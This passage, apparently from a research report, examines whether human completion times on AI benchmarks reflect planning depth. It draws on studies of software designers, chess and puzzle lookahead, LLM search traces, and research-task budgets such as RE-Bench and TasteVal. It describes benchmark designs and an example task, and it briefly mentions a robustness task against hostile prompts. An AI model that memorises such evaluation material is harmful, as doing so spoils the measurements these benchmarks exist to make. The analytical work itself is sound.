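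The range can be wide, as in the invented ten-minute log of a programmer fixing a date export. The programmer spent 225 of the 600 seconds (37.5%) deciding and planning. Suppose someone labels a video of the session. They label the last 75 seconds as thinking because the programmer sits back, and the 150 seconds spent choosing a fix as reading because the export function is on the screen. Adding the 125 seconds of real reading makes *R* 275 seconds. *U* is zero because the test run and the phone are both visible. The bounds are therefore 75 and 350 seconds, or 12.5% and 58% of the session. With only the keystroke log, they would be zero and 88%.

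On the published figures, deliberate planning could take as little as none of the time in real work, because Becker and colleagues give no figure for METR's thinking label. At most, it could take the whole share counted as comprehension, which is about 70% in the Pharo logs and 57.6% in Xia and colleagues' logs. The latter rises to 71% if we add all the time they counted as neither comprehension, navigation nor editing. This time is worth adding because they left pauses longer than five minutes out of comprehension. A seven-minute pause may well be a break, but it could also be time spent on a difficult decision.

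The top of the range isn't believable, because the sessions that Xia and colleagues replayed suggest that people spent a good part of the pauses finding things out. Pauses took about two thirds of the time in the Pharo data. Planning would account for about 7% of all the time if it took a tenth of the pauses, 16% if it took a quarter, and 33% if it took half. We can't tell from the logs which is closest.

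Ko and colleagues labelled only about a fifth of their students' time on video as reading code. That is much lower than the previous ceiling on planning time, and too low to be a true limit, because the students surely did some planning during the time labelled as searching, editing and testing.

### What designers say while they work

In a think-aloud study, people say what is on their minds while they work, and researchers sort the statements into kinds, such as reading the requirements, proposing a solution or planning what to do next. This can distinguish between kinds of thinking during pauses that look identical in a log. The method misses choices that an expert makes by instant recognition, because the expert has nothing to report, but these choices take only a second or two, so missing them hardly affects estimates of time. A bigger problem is that the statements don't measure how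 long the thinking took. Someone may take five seconds to state a decision that took five seconds to make, or one that took the whole preceding minute.

For *Planning and knowledge about strategies*, the work psychologist Sabine Sonnentag recorded 35 professional software designers, with an average of 6.6 years of experience, thinking aloud as they worked on a design task in a laboratory. She found that they did "very little explicit planning", although they knew many useful strategies. This is the most direct evidence that planning takes a small share of the time, and it comes from a design task, where one would expect more planning than in fixing a bug.

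But in that study, planning means planning the work process, such as deciding to settle the data format before the screens. Choosing the format itself is a decision about the product. A designer could spend an hour comparing formats without saying what order to do things in, and this would count as very little planning. In this report, deliberate planning includes both kinds of decision, so Sonnentag's finding limits only the time spent on process planning.

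In a second study, *Expertise in professional software design* (1998), Sonnentag gave 40 professionals a design task and picked out 12 high performers, based on peer nominations and the quality of their designs, and 12 moderate ones. The high performers did more "local planning", which generally means working out the next part of a job and leaving the rest for later, and they paid more attention to feedback. The moderate performers spent more of their effort analysing requirements and voicing thoughts unrelated to the task. The two groups had equally long experience.

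The best designers analyzed requirements less than the moderate performers did. They seem to have planned in small amounts throughout the work rather than thinking everything through at the start, which would make their planning particularly hard to find in a log or a video. The comparison doesn't establish that planning this way made them better, because skilled people may find it easier to see what the next part should be.

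### Watching professionals on their own tasks

Laboratory design tasks are very different from an ordinary working day. For *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?* (2012), Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues observed 28 professionals at seven companies in Germany and Spain. The developers chose their own tasks, mostly fixing bugs and adding features. Each thought aloud for 45 minutes while an observer took notes, then answered questions for another 45. The study doesn't report what share of time went to each activity, because the researchers chose not to measure quantities with such a small sample.

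A published extract from one observer's notes covers 12 minutes of a developer's work on a web application. The developer reads a ticket, fetches the latest code, publishes it to a local test server, runs the debugger, types something into a form, edits a configuration file, publishes again and returns to the debugger. About half of the 12 minutes went to fetching and publishing. None of the entries is a decision. The observer wrote questions in the margin to ask afterwards, including "Why debugging?" and "How known what to change?". The developer had made both choices while being watched and supposedly thinking aloud, but the notes record only the actions that followed.

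In the interviews, 26 of the 28 developers said they follow a recurring, structured strategy. For example, 16 start by reading the code to find where the change belongs, and three start with the documentation or requirements. The observers also saw 18 developers identify the problem, implement a solution and then test it. One completed this cycle twice in 45 minutes. Another changed the code several times while trying to fix a fault in the colours of a user interface, and had not fixed it when the session ended.

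Eight developers explained that they began at a particular place in the code because it is "always the starting point" in their company's systems. They or a colleague had learned at some point where to begin. Following a routine like this gives the work a definite order without much planning on the day.

Fourteen developers copied existing code or documentation and adapted it. Most said this saved effort, and some did it to avoid having to understand the consequences of a change. One copied code instead of restructuring the original because he didn't know where else the program used it and couldn't test every use afterwards. Another had to move a feature from a different customer's version. He pasted in large blocks of code, disabled them all, and then re-enabled methods one at a time as compiler errors showed they were missing. When the errors stopped, he had everything he needed. The errors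 determined nearly every next step, and he didn't try to understand how each method worked.

Observers saw nine developers take notes, which ranged from single function names to flow charts that they extended as they learned more. But the notes recorded how the existing program worked, and the developers discarded them after the task.

### Leaving the plan

Early researchers expected software designers to plan top-down and breadth-first. Top-down design means breaking a program into a few large parts and then breaking each part into smaller ones. Working breadth-first means outlining all the parts at one level before adding detail to any of them, rather than finishing one part before starting the next, which is called depth-first. In one of the first think-aloud studies of software design, Jeffries, Turner, Polson and Atwood (1981) described experts as breaking problems down in roughly the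 top-down, breadth-first way that textbooks recommended.

Willemien Visser, a cognitive psychologist who observed designers in industry for about 20 years, thinks textbooks influenced the description of experts as working top-down. In *Dynamic aspects of individual design activities* (2007), Visser quotes Jeffries and colleagues' view that a model of performance "ought to be related to accepted standards of good practice", and objects that this confuses what designers should do with what they do. Visser also argues in *Designing as Construction of Representations* (2007) that even Jeffries and colleagues' results show experts departing from top-down order.

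Visser's best-known case is a mechanical engineer specifying the control system for an automated machine-tool installation. *More or less following a plan during design* reports that the engineer described his work as following a hierarchical plan. But when Visser watched him, he followed the plan only as long as doing so took the least mental effort, and dropped it whenever something else became more attractive. The installation first shaped metal rods and then finished them, and many of the finishing operations resembled shaping operations. So while specifying a shaping operation, he would often jump ahead to write the matching finishing one, or notice an error in one he had already written.

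Visser calls this way of working opportunistic. She reviewed 15 studies of design in various fields, and all but one showed at least one factor that drew designers away from a systematic order. Raymonde Guindon's studies of software designers, published between 1987 and 1990, are among the best known that support this view. However, one factor per study is a low threshold, and it doesn't show how much of the work was done out of order.

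Other researchers saw mostly order in similar behaviour. In 1991, Simon Davies described program design as "broadly top-down with opportunistic local episodes", nearly the reverse of Visser's summary. In *Structured and opportunistic processing in design* (1995), Linden Ball and Thomas Ormerod argued that researchers had exaggerated opportunism by defining it too loosely. They thought much of the apparent jumping about was a mixture of breadth-first and depth-first work.

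Visser accepts that designers work in both of those ways, but says they do so only locally and occasionally. She also prefers the opportunistic model because it is more general, with strict top-down order as a special case. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model that permits any order can't fail a test of order. Ball and Ormerod made a similar complaint. Comparisons between groups of designers haven't settled the matter either. *Assessing the cognitive consequences of the object-oriented approach*, a survey of research on one style of programming, cites two studies with contradictory findings on whether that style makes design more or less opportunistic.

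The engineer sincerely reported a plan that he did not follow, and Visser found that designers' accounts of their work often differ from what they do. The 26 developers who told Roehm and colleagues that they follow a structured strategy may therefore have been describing how they like to work. Observers saw 18 developers follow the three steps, which is firmer evidence.

### Does opportunistic mean unplanned?

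People who respond to whatever turns up may still be planning a lot, because "opportunistic" describes the order of the work, not how much thought went into it. A designer who leaves the expected order may have had no plan, or may have just revised one.

Some of the evidence fits the first reading. Sonnentag's designers voiced very little explicit planning, and the developer who let the compiler determine his next step needed almost none. *Recording and Interpreting Developer Behaviour in Programming Tasks* (Schröer and Koschke, 2024) also shows people working out what to do as they go. Schröer and Koschke asked volunteers to make a small change to JabRef, a reference manager, with no time limit. ThePARTICIPANTS either added a missing "Save" button or repaired a faulty button. From more than 300 attempts, Schröer and Koschke kept 51 recordings, 32 of successful attempts and 19 of serious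 attempts that failed. Times ranged from under ten minutes to almost two hours.

Most recordings had an investigation phase with a lot of browsing, an editing phase, and a validation phase in which people looked over the code again and ran the program. Throughout, people kept going back, either to restart from a better point they had found using what they had just learned, or to scroll back and forth between two places. They would have had little reason to do this if they had a complete plan after the first look.

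Yet in the same recordings, more than half of the participants reopened the files with the instructions and notes just before they began editing, which suggests deliberation. They may have forgotten a detail or been checking an intended change against what the task required. Schröer and Koschke logged actions in the editor, not thoughts, and they don't report how long each phase took, so their data don't show which.

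Other findings support the second reading, in which designers have a plan and keep revising it. Visser's engineer had a plan and followed it unless something better came up. Visser argues that experts can leave a plan because they can return to it later without much trouble. Several studies she cites, including one by Guindon and colleagues, found that designers choose a central idea early and keep it while much else changes. Thomas Green wrote in 1980 that good programmers "leap intuitively ahead, from stepping stone to stepping stone" towards a vision of the finished program, and only afterwards build a proper path between the stones. Such a programmer's edits would look disorderly even though the programmer knew where they were leading.

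The history of the term "opportunistic" also suggests that opportunistic design can involve deliberate planning. Researchers who call design opportunistic usually trace the idea to a 1979 study by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth of how people plan a day of errands. The participants' only task was planning, and they did it opportunistically.

Ball and Christensen (2019), in *Advancing an Understanding of Design Cognition and Design Metacognition*, reviewed research on how designers think and found a consistent role for metacognition, or monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking. They also list mental simulation, or imagining how a design would work, among the core strategies with good evidence. People who only reacted to the latest event would have little use for either. High performers in Sonnentag's comparison combined local planning with attention to feedback, which is how frequent revision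 of a plan would look to an observer.

On balance, experienced designers who work opportunistically seem to be revising a plan rather than working without one. People making small repairs in unfamiliar code, as in the JabRef tasks, may never have had much of a plan to revise. In both cases, acting in an opportunistic order doesn't show that people had no plan, because the order of their actions isn't enough to tell us what they were thinking.

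Revising a plan could take up very little of a task or a substantial part of it. If a programmer changes course 30 times during a four-hour task and thinks for five seconds each time, the revisions take two and a half minutes, or 1% of the task. If each takes a minute, they take half an hour, or 12.5%. METR's labellers would probably miss most of this planning in both cases, but they could spot a single half-hour of planning at the start much more easily.

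Visser also suggests that laboratory studies tend to find more systematic work because real projects offer more possible next actions, such as using information from a colleague who happens to walk past, and designers weigh the effort each would take. METR's baseliners work alone on self-contained tasks, in conditions closer to those of a laboratory. Their work may well be more orderly than a typical day in a software company, and any planning they do may come in larger blocks.

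### Planning before the clock starts

A timed task usually begins after somebody has decided what to build. Visser followed one industrial project in which mechanical designers specified what a machine's control software had to do, a software engineer then designed the program, and a team that included both professions tested it. A typical coding benchmark starts no earlier than the design of the program. Its instructions specify the result and its automatic tests define success, so the human completion time excludes the equivalent of the mechanical designers' work.

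A full specification still leaves choices open. It may require a program to list events by date without specifying how to store them, and the time a baseliner spends on that choice counts toward the completion time. But the people who wrote the benchmark task have already chosen the goal, left out the features that weren't worth building, and made sure that the job can be done in one piece. The completion time doesn't include the thinking they did.

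The issues in METR's 2025 trial came from real projects, but they too had been through some planning, since developers had to split the large ones beforehand. Splitting a feature sensibly requires working out which parts depend on which and what order to build them in. The developers also gave time estimates in advance, which are hard to make without some idea of the solution. By the time they started recording, they may have had only the smaller decisions left.

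Suppose a developer spends two hours deciding what a new feature should do and dividing it into four issues, then spends two hours on each issue, including ten minutes of planning. Recordings of the work on the issues would show 40 minutes of planning in eight hours, or 8%. Over the whole ten hours, planning took two hours and 40 minutes, or 27%. These figures are invented, but they show that a low share of planning in the recordings wouldn't imply a low share for the whole feature.

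Short observation sessions have the same limitation. The developer chasing the colour fault in Roehm and colleagues' study had started on it the day before, so any thinking he did before the session fell outside the 45 minutes observed. Planning can also happen after the stage set aside for it. The team Visser observed in the testing stage was also redesigning the control software.

An AI agent that receives a finished specification benefits from early planning that someone else did. So did the baseliner, which makes the comparison between them fair. But the agent's success does not show whether it could have written the specification or divided the project sensibly. An eight-hour rating for a specified task is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would handle eight hours of work that began with a vague request.

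## Does more thinking time mean looking further ahead?

More thinking time does not reliably mean looking further ahead. Psychologists typically estimate that people look about three to six moves ahead in board games and puzzles. In these experiments, extra thinking time added little depth, while practice let people look further ahead in less time. So even if we knew exactly how many minutes a programmer spent planning, we couldn't tell from that how far ahead they had planned.

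### Chess players thinking aloud

In the classic study, published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed a position to chess players, including some of the world's best, and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. Gobet repeated the experiment in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998) with 48 Swiss players and one of de Groot's positions. The players had up to 30 minutes and could not move the pieces.

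To measure depth, Gobet transcribed what each player said and wrote out every line of play it contained. A line is a possible first move, the opponent's reply, the answer to that reply, and so on. He counted depth in plies, where one ply is a single move by either side. A five-ply line contains the move the player is considering, two replies by the opponent, and two later moves by the player.

| Players | Minutes spent | First moves analysed | Average depth (plies) | Greatest depth (plies) |
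|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's 5 grandmasters | 9.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| De Groot's 5 experts | 12.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 12 Swiss masters | 11.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 12 Swiss experts | 14.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 12 Swiss Class A players | 18.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 12 Swiss Class B players | 16.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

"Expert" is the rating class just below master, and Classes A and B are the next two below that. De Groot didn't report average depths, so the averages given here for his study are a later researcher's estimate.

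The Class A players thought for nearly twice as long as the grandmasters but looked 1.7 plies less far ahead on average. Within the Swiss sample, the differences in time could be due to chance, but the difference in average depth between masters and Class B players probably isn't. Greater average depth was associated with better moves, while longer thinking was associated with slightly worse ones, perhaps because players who can't find a good move keep looking.

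In the one transcript Gobet prints in full, an expert thought for 13 minutes and followed 12 lines, starting from eight different first moves. His longest line was nine plies, but his average was under four. The winning move was not among the eight, and the move he chose scored one out of five for quality. The longest line in the whole sample, 23 plies, came from a Class A player. Gobet suggests this player couldn't judge the positions he was imagining until he reached a very simple endgame, so he didn't know when to stop.

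This position was fairly easy, which may be why the search depths were low. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, used complex positions and found that strong masters searched much more and much deeper, with some measures ten times as high as in earlier studies. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeated de Groot's study with 22 players and supported his overall conclusions, although its top players searched faster than his. No single figure describes how far people look ahead, because it depends on the position as well as the player.

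### Working out depth from the moves alone

Players who think aloud may leave things out. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead estimated depth from players' moves. Their game, four-in-a-row, resembles tic-tac-toe on a board of four rows and nine columns. They wrote a program that plays it, then adjusted the program's settings until its moves resembled a particular person's. The program chooses a move as follows.

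1. It scores a board by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, and multiplying each count by a weight. The opponent's patterns count against the player.
2. It scores the board that each legal move would produce, drops the moves that score far below the best, and selects the most promising.
3. It scores the opponent's replies to that move, assumes the opponent will pick the most damaging one, and corrects the move's score to match.
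4. It continues from whichever line now has the best score. After each round there is a fixed chance that the search stops.
5. It plays the move with the highest score.

The program also imitates human mistakes by overlooking some patterns at random, adding random errors to its scores and occasionally making a random move.

Suppose move A scores 2 and move B scores 1.5. Without further search, the program plays A. Another round of search shows that the opponent's three replies to A lead to scores of 5, 4 and 0.5. The opponent would choose the last, so A is now worth 0.5 and the program ranks B higher. A person who plays B here may have looked at least one reply ahead, or may just value the patterns differently.

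One such move proves little, but people in one of the experiments made about 137 each. The researchers looked for the settings, θ, that give the largest value of

$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_i \log P(m_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the *i*-th position the person faced, *mᵢ* is the move they made, and *P* is the chance that the program makes the same move with settings θ. No simple formula gives *P*, so the researchers estimated it by running the program many times and comparing its moves with the person's. They then ran the fitted program on 5,482 positions and took the average length of the line it rated best for both sides as the person's planning depth. This depth depends mainly on the chance of stopping. Someone who keeps making moves that look good only after a long search gets a low chance of stopping, and so a high depth.

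The estimated planning depth for most people was four to six plies. The program predicted 41% of moves that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, and its searches also helped predict how long people took and where they looked. But the depth estimates are probably somewhat too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and a version of the program that stops once its decision is unlikely to change gives lower estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues also say that only the first few moves of such a plan are concrete.

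In one experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and came to search about one ply deeper, even though they played slightly faster. In another, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They searched only about 0.6 of a ply deeper with 20 seconds than with 5, and they didn't play any better with more time. The fitted settings suggest that they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of searching deeper.

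### Why extra time adds so little depth

With *K* options at each of *N* steps, there are *Kᴺ* possible sequences. If someone checked them all at a constant speed, then thinking *r* times as long would let them look further by

$$\Delta N = \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

steps. With ten options at each step, thinking four times as long adds 0.6 of a step, and a whole extra step takes ten times as long. The match with the four-in-a-row experiment is partly luck, because real players skip most of the options and didn't use all the time they had.

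People look further ahead by skipping some possibilities. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied which ones they skip. Their 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen and moved between them with two keys, gaining or losing an amount with each move. After learning where each key led from each box, they had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight key presses. With eight presses, there are 256 possible sequences. For some volunteers, the best sequence often went through a large loss to reach an even larger gain.

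Of the several models of how people chose that the researchers compared, the best assumed that people had some chance at each step of stopping and ignoring everything beyond it. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss, and people kept stopping there even when it cost them money. There is therefore no single planning depth to report. If, for illustration, the chance of stopping were 20% after an ordinary step and 50% after a large loss, a person would reach the fifth step 41% of the time, but only 26% of the time if one of the first four steps was a large loss.

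A programmer might do the same by rejecting a library upgrade because it would break 60 tests, without asking how much work it would save over the next year. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found that people also skip unlikely branches. A programmer who does that could easily fail to consider how the code behaves on the one night a year when the clocks go back.

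Planning time can also go into replanning. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, Snider and colleagues had people choose a path through rewards scrolling down a screen. The participants looked five steps ahead if they followed each plan until it ran out, but only four if they made a new plan at every step.

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) varied how far ahead people needed to plan. It gave 65 people puzzles in which they had to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing the same point twice. In some puzzles, heading for the nearest gem always worked. In others, people had to plan up to eight gems ahead to avoid a dead end. On their first attempts, people's planning depth mostly matched what the puzzle required.

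Completion time was a poor guide to how far ahead a puzzle required people to plan. In the paper's regression, small puzzles that required planning five gems ahead took about 13 seconds, while large puzzles that required planning one gem ahead took about 17. The large puzzles had more gems to collect, so some of the extra time probably went into tracing a longer path.

Thinking time does give some information about how far ahead people look, though. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where a deeper search leads to a better move. The link was stronger for better players. A long pause by a skilled player is therefore weak evidence that the position rewards looking ahead.

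### Long thinking that stays shallow

A person can spend a long time comparing options without looking further ahead. Suppose a programmer needs a library to read a spreadsheet for a report that will run once. Trying each of 12 candidates on the file takes five minutes, so the choice takes an hour. Nothing later depends on which library the programmer picks, as long as it reads the file. The Class A chess players did something similar when they analysed twice as many first moves as the masters but followed them less far.

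Language models can do this too. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row and counted the moves mentioned in the models' written reasoning before each turn. Across 14 models, the longest sequence of moves considered in a turn averaged only 1.78 plies. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but once the researchers accounted for that, looking further ahead made no difference. The models date from about 2025, and newer ones may search differently. The comparison with people's four to six plies is loose, because the models' figure comes from written reasoning and the figure for people comes from a program fitted to their moves.

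Other long searches are for a single obscure fact. A program runs on a developer's laptop but can't find "report.csv" on the server. After 50 minutes, the developer learns that the server treats capital and small letters in file names as different, and that the file is named "Report.csv". The fix takes five seconds, and no choice along the way required looking ahead.

A hard inference can take just as long. Suppose a map program puts its rotated labels in the wrong place, and a programmer spends 40 minutes working out that the program has to rotate each label before moving it. The reasoning may have ten steps, but all of them are about the existing code. The programmer doesn't have to consider any later work, and can confirm the answer by checking that the labels appear in the right place.

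Checking finished work also adds hours. Comparing 500 customer records with the originals after moving them to a new database takes just over two hours at 15 seconds each, and each comparison requires only the two records on the screen. But rechecking can also involve looking further ahead. Gobet's chess masters averaged 4.9 immediate returns to the move they had just analysed, compared with 1.7 for Class B players, and they may have followed the move further each time.

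### The lookahead a clock misses

One objection to measuring planning by its share of the time is that long thinking can have little depth. A more serious one is that a choice can be quick and still deep, as when a maintainer remembers why an odd line of code has to stay.

Gobet argues that strong chess players remember many patterns of pieces, along with the moves that usually follow and a judgement of who is winning. Recognising a pattern can bring several of those moves to mind with hardly any search, and the remembered judgement can make further search unnecessary. This could explain why, in an experiment he cites, an international master and a grandmaster looked 3.6 moves ahead on average, while lower-ranked masters looked 5.1 moves ahead.

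*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory called "plan-until-habit" that works in a similar way. A person looks a few steps ahead, then uses past experience to estimate the value of everything beyond. For example, an engineer might refuse to let two programs write to the same database table. She looks ahead only to the point where both programs exist, then remembers the months of conflicting updates that followed on an earlier job.

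Reading can also prepare people to look ahead. The volunteers in the experiment with six boxes had to learn the connections before they could plan. A programmer who reads code for three hours and then settles on a design in five minutes has spent under 3% of the time planning, but may have needed all three hours to predict what each design would lead to. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* gives some support for this. Chess experts searched deeper and considered fewer alternatives in the kinds of position they specialised in than in other positions.

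A small share of planning time therefore limits, at most, how much people could have looked ahead during the task itself. It doesn't prove that their decisions were shallow.

### Would looking further have changed the choice?

Even if the objection is right, long hours on a task don't show that its decisions were deep. If the engineer did her lookahead in an earlier job, the hours of the present task don't include it. And a newcomer may need to read for a long time even for a shallow task such as adding comments.

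A better approach is to look for decisions that programmers later undid, which a project's version history often shows. If a programmer saves events in local time and has to convert everything to universal time five pieces of work later, they needed to look further ahead than they did, and the gap gives a rough estimate of how far. This method works however long the original decision took.

Reversals only reveal the deep choices that went wrong, though. If a task contains *D* deep choices and people get a fraction *e* of them wrong, the expected number of reversals is

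$$R = D \times e$$

assuming that they notice and correct every mistake. Two reversals could mean two deep choices that both went wrong, or 20 with an error rate of 10%. Experts who remember the consequences would make few reversals even on a task full of deep choices, so it would help to compare them with newcomers doing the same task. Some reversals also happen because a customer changed the requirements, which nobody could have foreseen from the code. And some bad choices are never reversed because the trouble starts after the task ends.

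The most direct test is to compare the options themselves. Russek and colleagues used a chess program, Stockfish, to find the best move after a search of depth 1 and after one of depth 15. In outline, the benefit of looking further is

$$B = Q(a_{15}) - Q(a_1)$$

where *a₁* and *a₁₅* are the moves chosen by the shallow and deep searches, and *Q* is the quality of a move as estimated by a deep search. If both searches choose the same move, *B* is zero. The result describes the position, so it doesn't matter whether a player found the move by calculation or from memory. This is close to the definition of decision depth, but it also measures how much the deeper choice is worth.

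For software, one could build both versions, continue each with the same later work, and record when one becomes better than the other. This would take a lot of work. Testing every combination of ten two-way choices would require 1,024 versions, though changing one choice at a time would require only eleven, including the original.

The lookahead that people or machines visibly do may not affect what they choose. Chen and colleagues removed selected paragraphs from the models' written reasoning and found that the models' moves depended mostly on the shallow parts. The models wrote out some longer lines, but a formula that ignored everything after the first move predicted their choices better than one that used the whole search. A programmer who talks through five future consequences may likewise be basing the decision on the first.

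### From board games to code

The figure of three to six plies doesn't transfer directly to programming. A game's rules fix the size of a step and define every legal move, but a programmer's next step could be one edit or a whole component, and the options are open-ended. Van Opheusden and colleagues only speculate that experts also search better in more complex games, and their program covers only two-player games without chance.

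Programmers can also test an idea instead of imagining the result, which Gobet's players were not allowed to do. On the other hand, programmers can draw diagrams and come back to a decision the next day, which may let them plan further ahead than a chess player can in 30 minutes.

The effects of familiarity seem more likely to carry over. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) found that a model looking one move ahead matched the behaviour of people new to a game slightly better than one looking three moves ahead. METR's baseliners are between novices and experts, and may well look less far ahead in the parts of a task that are new to them.

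The log, video and think-aloud studies of programmers timed activities or sorted statements, but didn't estimate how many steps ahead anyone looked. An experiment modelled on the gem puzzles could estimate this. Researchers would give programmers a series of design choices, each with a list of the work to follow, and vary how many pieces of that work, from one to five, had to be done before the better option became apparent. If programmers chose well when it took up to three pieces, but no better than chance when it took more, three would be a reasonable estimate of how far ahead they look. The consequences would have to be unfamiliar so that programmers couldn't answer from memory.

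## Do research tasks fill their hours differently?

The seven machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench are all rated at eight hours because METR gave people eight hours for each and then scored what they had achieved. The rating is therefore a time limit and doesn't show how long the work takes to complete.

Researchers probably spend more of their hours than ordinary programmers do waiting for experiments and working on ideas that fail. They recall spending little time choosing what to try, but a five-minute choice can determine how the next hour of computing is used. In one large experiment, the quality of those choices made a huge difference.

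### A budget instead of a completion time

For RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, rather than timing how long they took to reach a target. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that reaches this average counts as passing an eight-hour task.

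Suppose four people score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. The pass mark is 0.6, so two of them would fail. If they had all worked more slowly, the pass mark would have been lower, but the rating would still have been eight hours. People could use AI tools on these tasks, which may have raised the pass mark.

A fixed amount of time suits these tasks because most have no natural end. In two of them, the goal is to make a program faster, and the score is the logarithm of its running time. Cutting the time from 100 seconds to 50 counts as much as cutting it from ten to five, and someone with another hour might make the program faster still. Other tasks include repairing a damaged language model and turning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a useful chatbot.

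In one task, the researcher chooses small experiments to work out the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation on training a language model. A larger model gets fewer training steps for the same computation, so the researcher has to balance size against steps, and must also predict how well the resulting model will do. Each trial run must use less than a fiftieth of the full amount. The score combines the final model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with the error in the researcher's prediction. The value of each trial run depends on which others the researcher makes, because three runs with models of nearly the same size could all go smoothly and still be a poor basis for predicting a much larger run.

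METR (2026), in a note on comparing people and agents by cost, points out that agents beat people on RE-Bench at small budgets but lost to them at large ones. People's scores were evidently still rising after the agents' gains had slowed. A pass mark at eight hours measures performance only at that point, so an agent that fails could have been well ahead of people after one hour.

RE-Bench supplied half of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's original suite. Many of the human times for the longest tasks were budgets that METR had chosen in advance.

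### Where research time goes

Research consists mainly of choosing a question or an experiment, building the experiment, waiting for it to run, and interpreting the result. Most of the evidence on how people divide their time among these activities comes from memory, which calls for caution because the developers in METR's 2025 trial could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

Deciding what to study and how seems to take the least time. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described forming hypotheses and planning as vital, but their accounts suggested that these take up relatively little of a project. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports that defining the problem took about eight of roughly 80 hours, or 10%, in a ten-day project on generating exam questions with AI.

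Building took far more of that project's time. Collecting and formatting data took 12.5%, and building and running the chain of programs took 52.5%, even though AI agents wrote all the questions. An older survey of data-mining practitioners by Munson, at Sandia National Laboratories, also found that the central step, building the models, took only 14% of a typical project's time. The rest went to preparing data and using the results.

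Building can't always be separated from choosing. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to shorten the training of a small language model. They recalled spending an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together made training 9.8% faster. Most of their time on the contest went into ideas that failed. One estimated spending about 20 hours tinkering before finding the first sign of one improvement. Once an idea worked, finishing it was usually quick, and in one case took ten minutes.

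Contributors spent these hours largely because they couldn't predict which attempts would fail, so more hours of this kind don't imply more lookahead. The hours also leave little trace in the finished code. One contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experimenting for a fairly small patch, while a language model that METR asked to estimate the effort from the code and discussion put it at about seven hours.

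One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, on top of the time he attributed to his 18 improvements. That adds about 28 hours per improvement. But METR also summarises a contributor's background thinking as "several days", so the estimate is very uncertain.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) sorted the elapsed time of AI agents that were training other models. Waiting for training, submitting results and having them graded together took between 35% and 95% of each run's time. The run at 35% also had 36% of its time unlabelled, so its true share may have been higher. On one of the five benchmarks, a set of competition maths problems, the share was at least 76% in all six runs. The share would probably be lower for people, because they read and write code more slowly than agents while training takes just as long. People can also do something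 useful while they wait, as they can during software builds.

There is least evidence about the time spent interpreting results, because surveys tend to combine it with other work. For example, Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* reports that 347 readers of *The Scientist* worked an average of 52 hours a week, and that experiments, writing and reading took more than half of that time. An hour recorded as "performing experiments" could include any of the four parts.

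### TasteVal: choosing experiments without building them

Even an exact breakdown of the hours would not show how much the choice of experiments matters. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this by separating the person or model that chooses the experiments from the agent that carries them out. They measured experimental taste, their term for skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

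The benchmark's eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The researcher, either a human expert or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a processor widely used for AI) and reports the results. The agent is not allowed to suggest what to try next or explain why something worked. If a description leaves research decisions open, a monitoring program sends it back.

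Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret but published an example they didn't use. The researcher must select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about five billion, in nine languages that count equally towards the score. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. A sample first experiment gives every language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text four to five times. The researcher can describe this experiment in a short paragraph, but the coding agent then has to build the selection, train the model and measure the loss in each language.

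Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Before starting, each expert spent four to 16 paid hours reviewing the literature. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Both experts and models had 40 hours of processor time to use within 120 elapsed hours.

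The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

*C(s)* is the processor time needed to reach a score of *s*, where *s* is the lower of the two runs' final scores. *M* is the expert's *C(s)* divided by the model's. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, *M* is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert passed after ten, *M* is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged these ratios over six runs per task and then over the tasks. For models far from the expert level, they used another model as an intermediate point of comparison.

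| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (simple baseline = 0, best expert = 1) | Experiments proposed per run |
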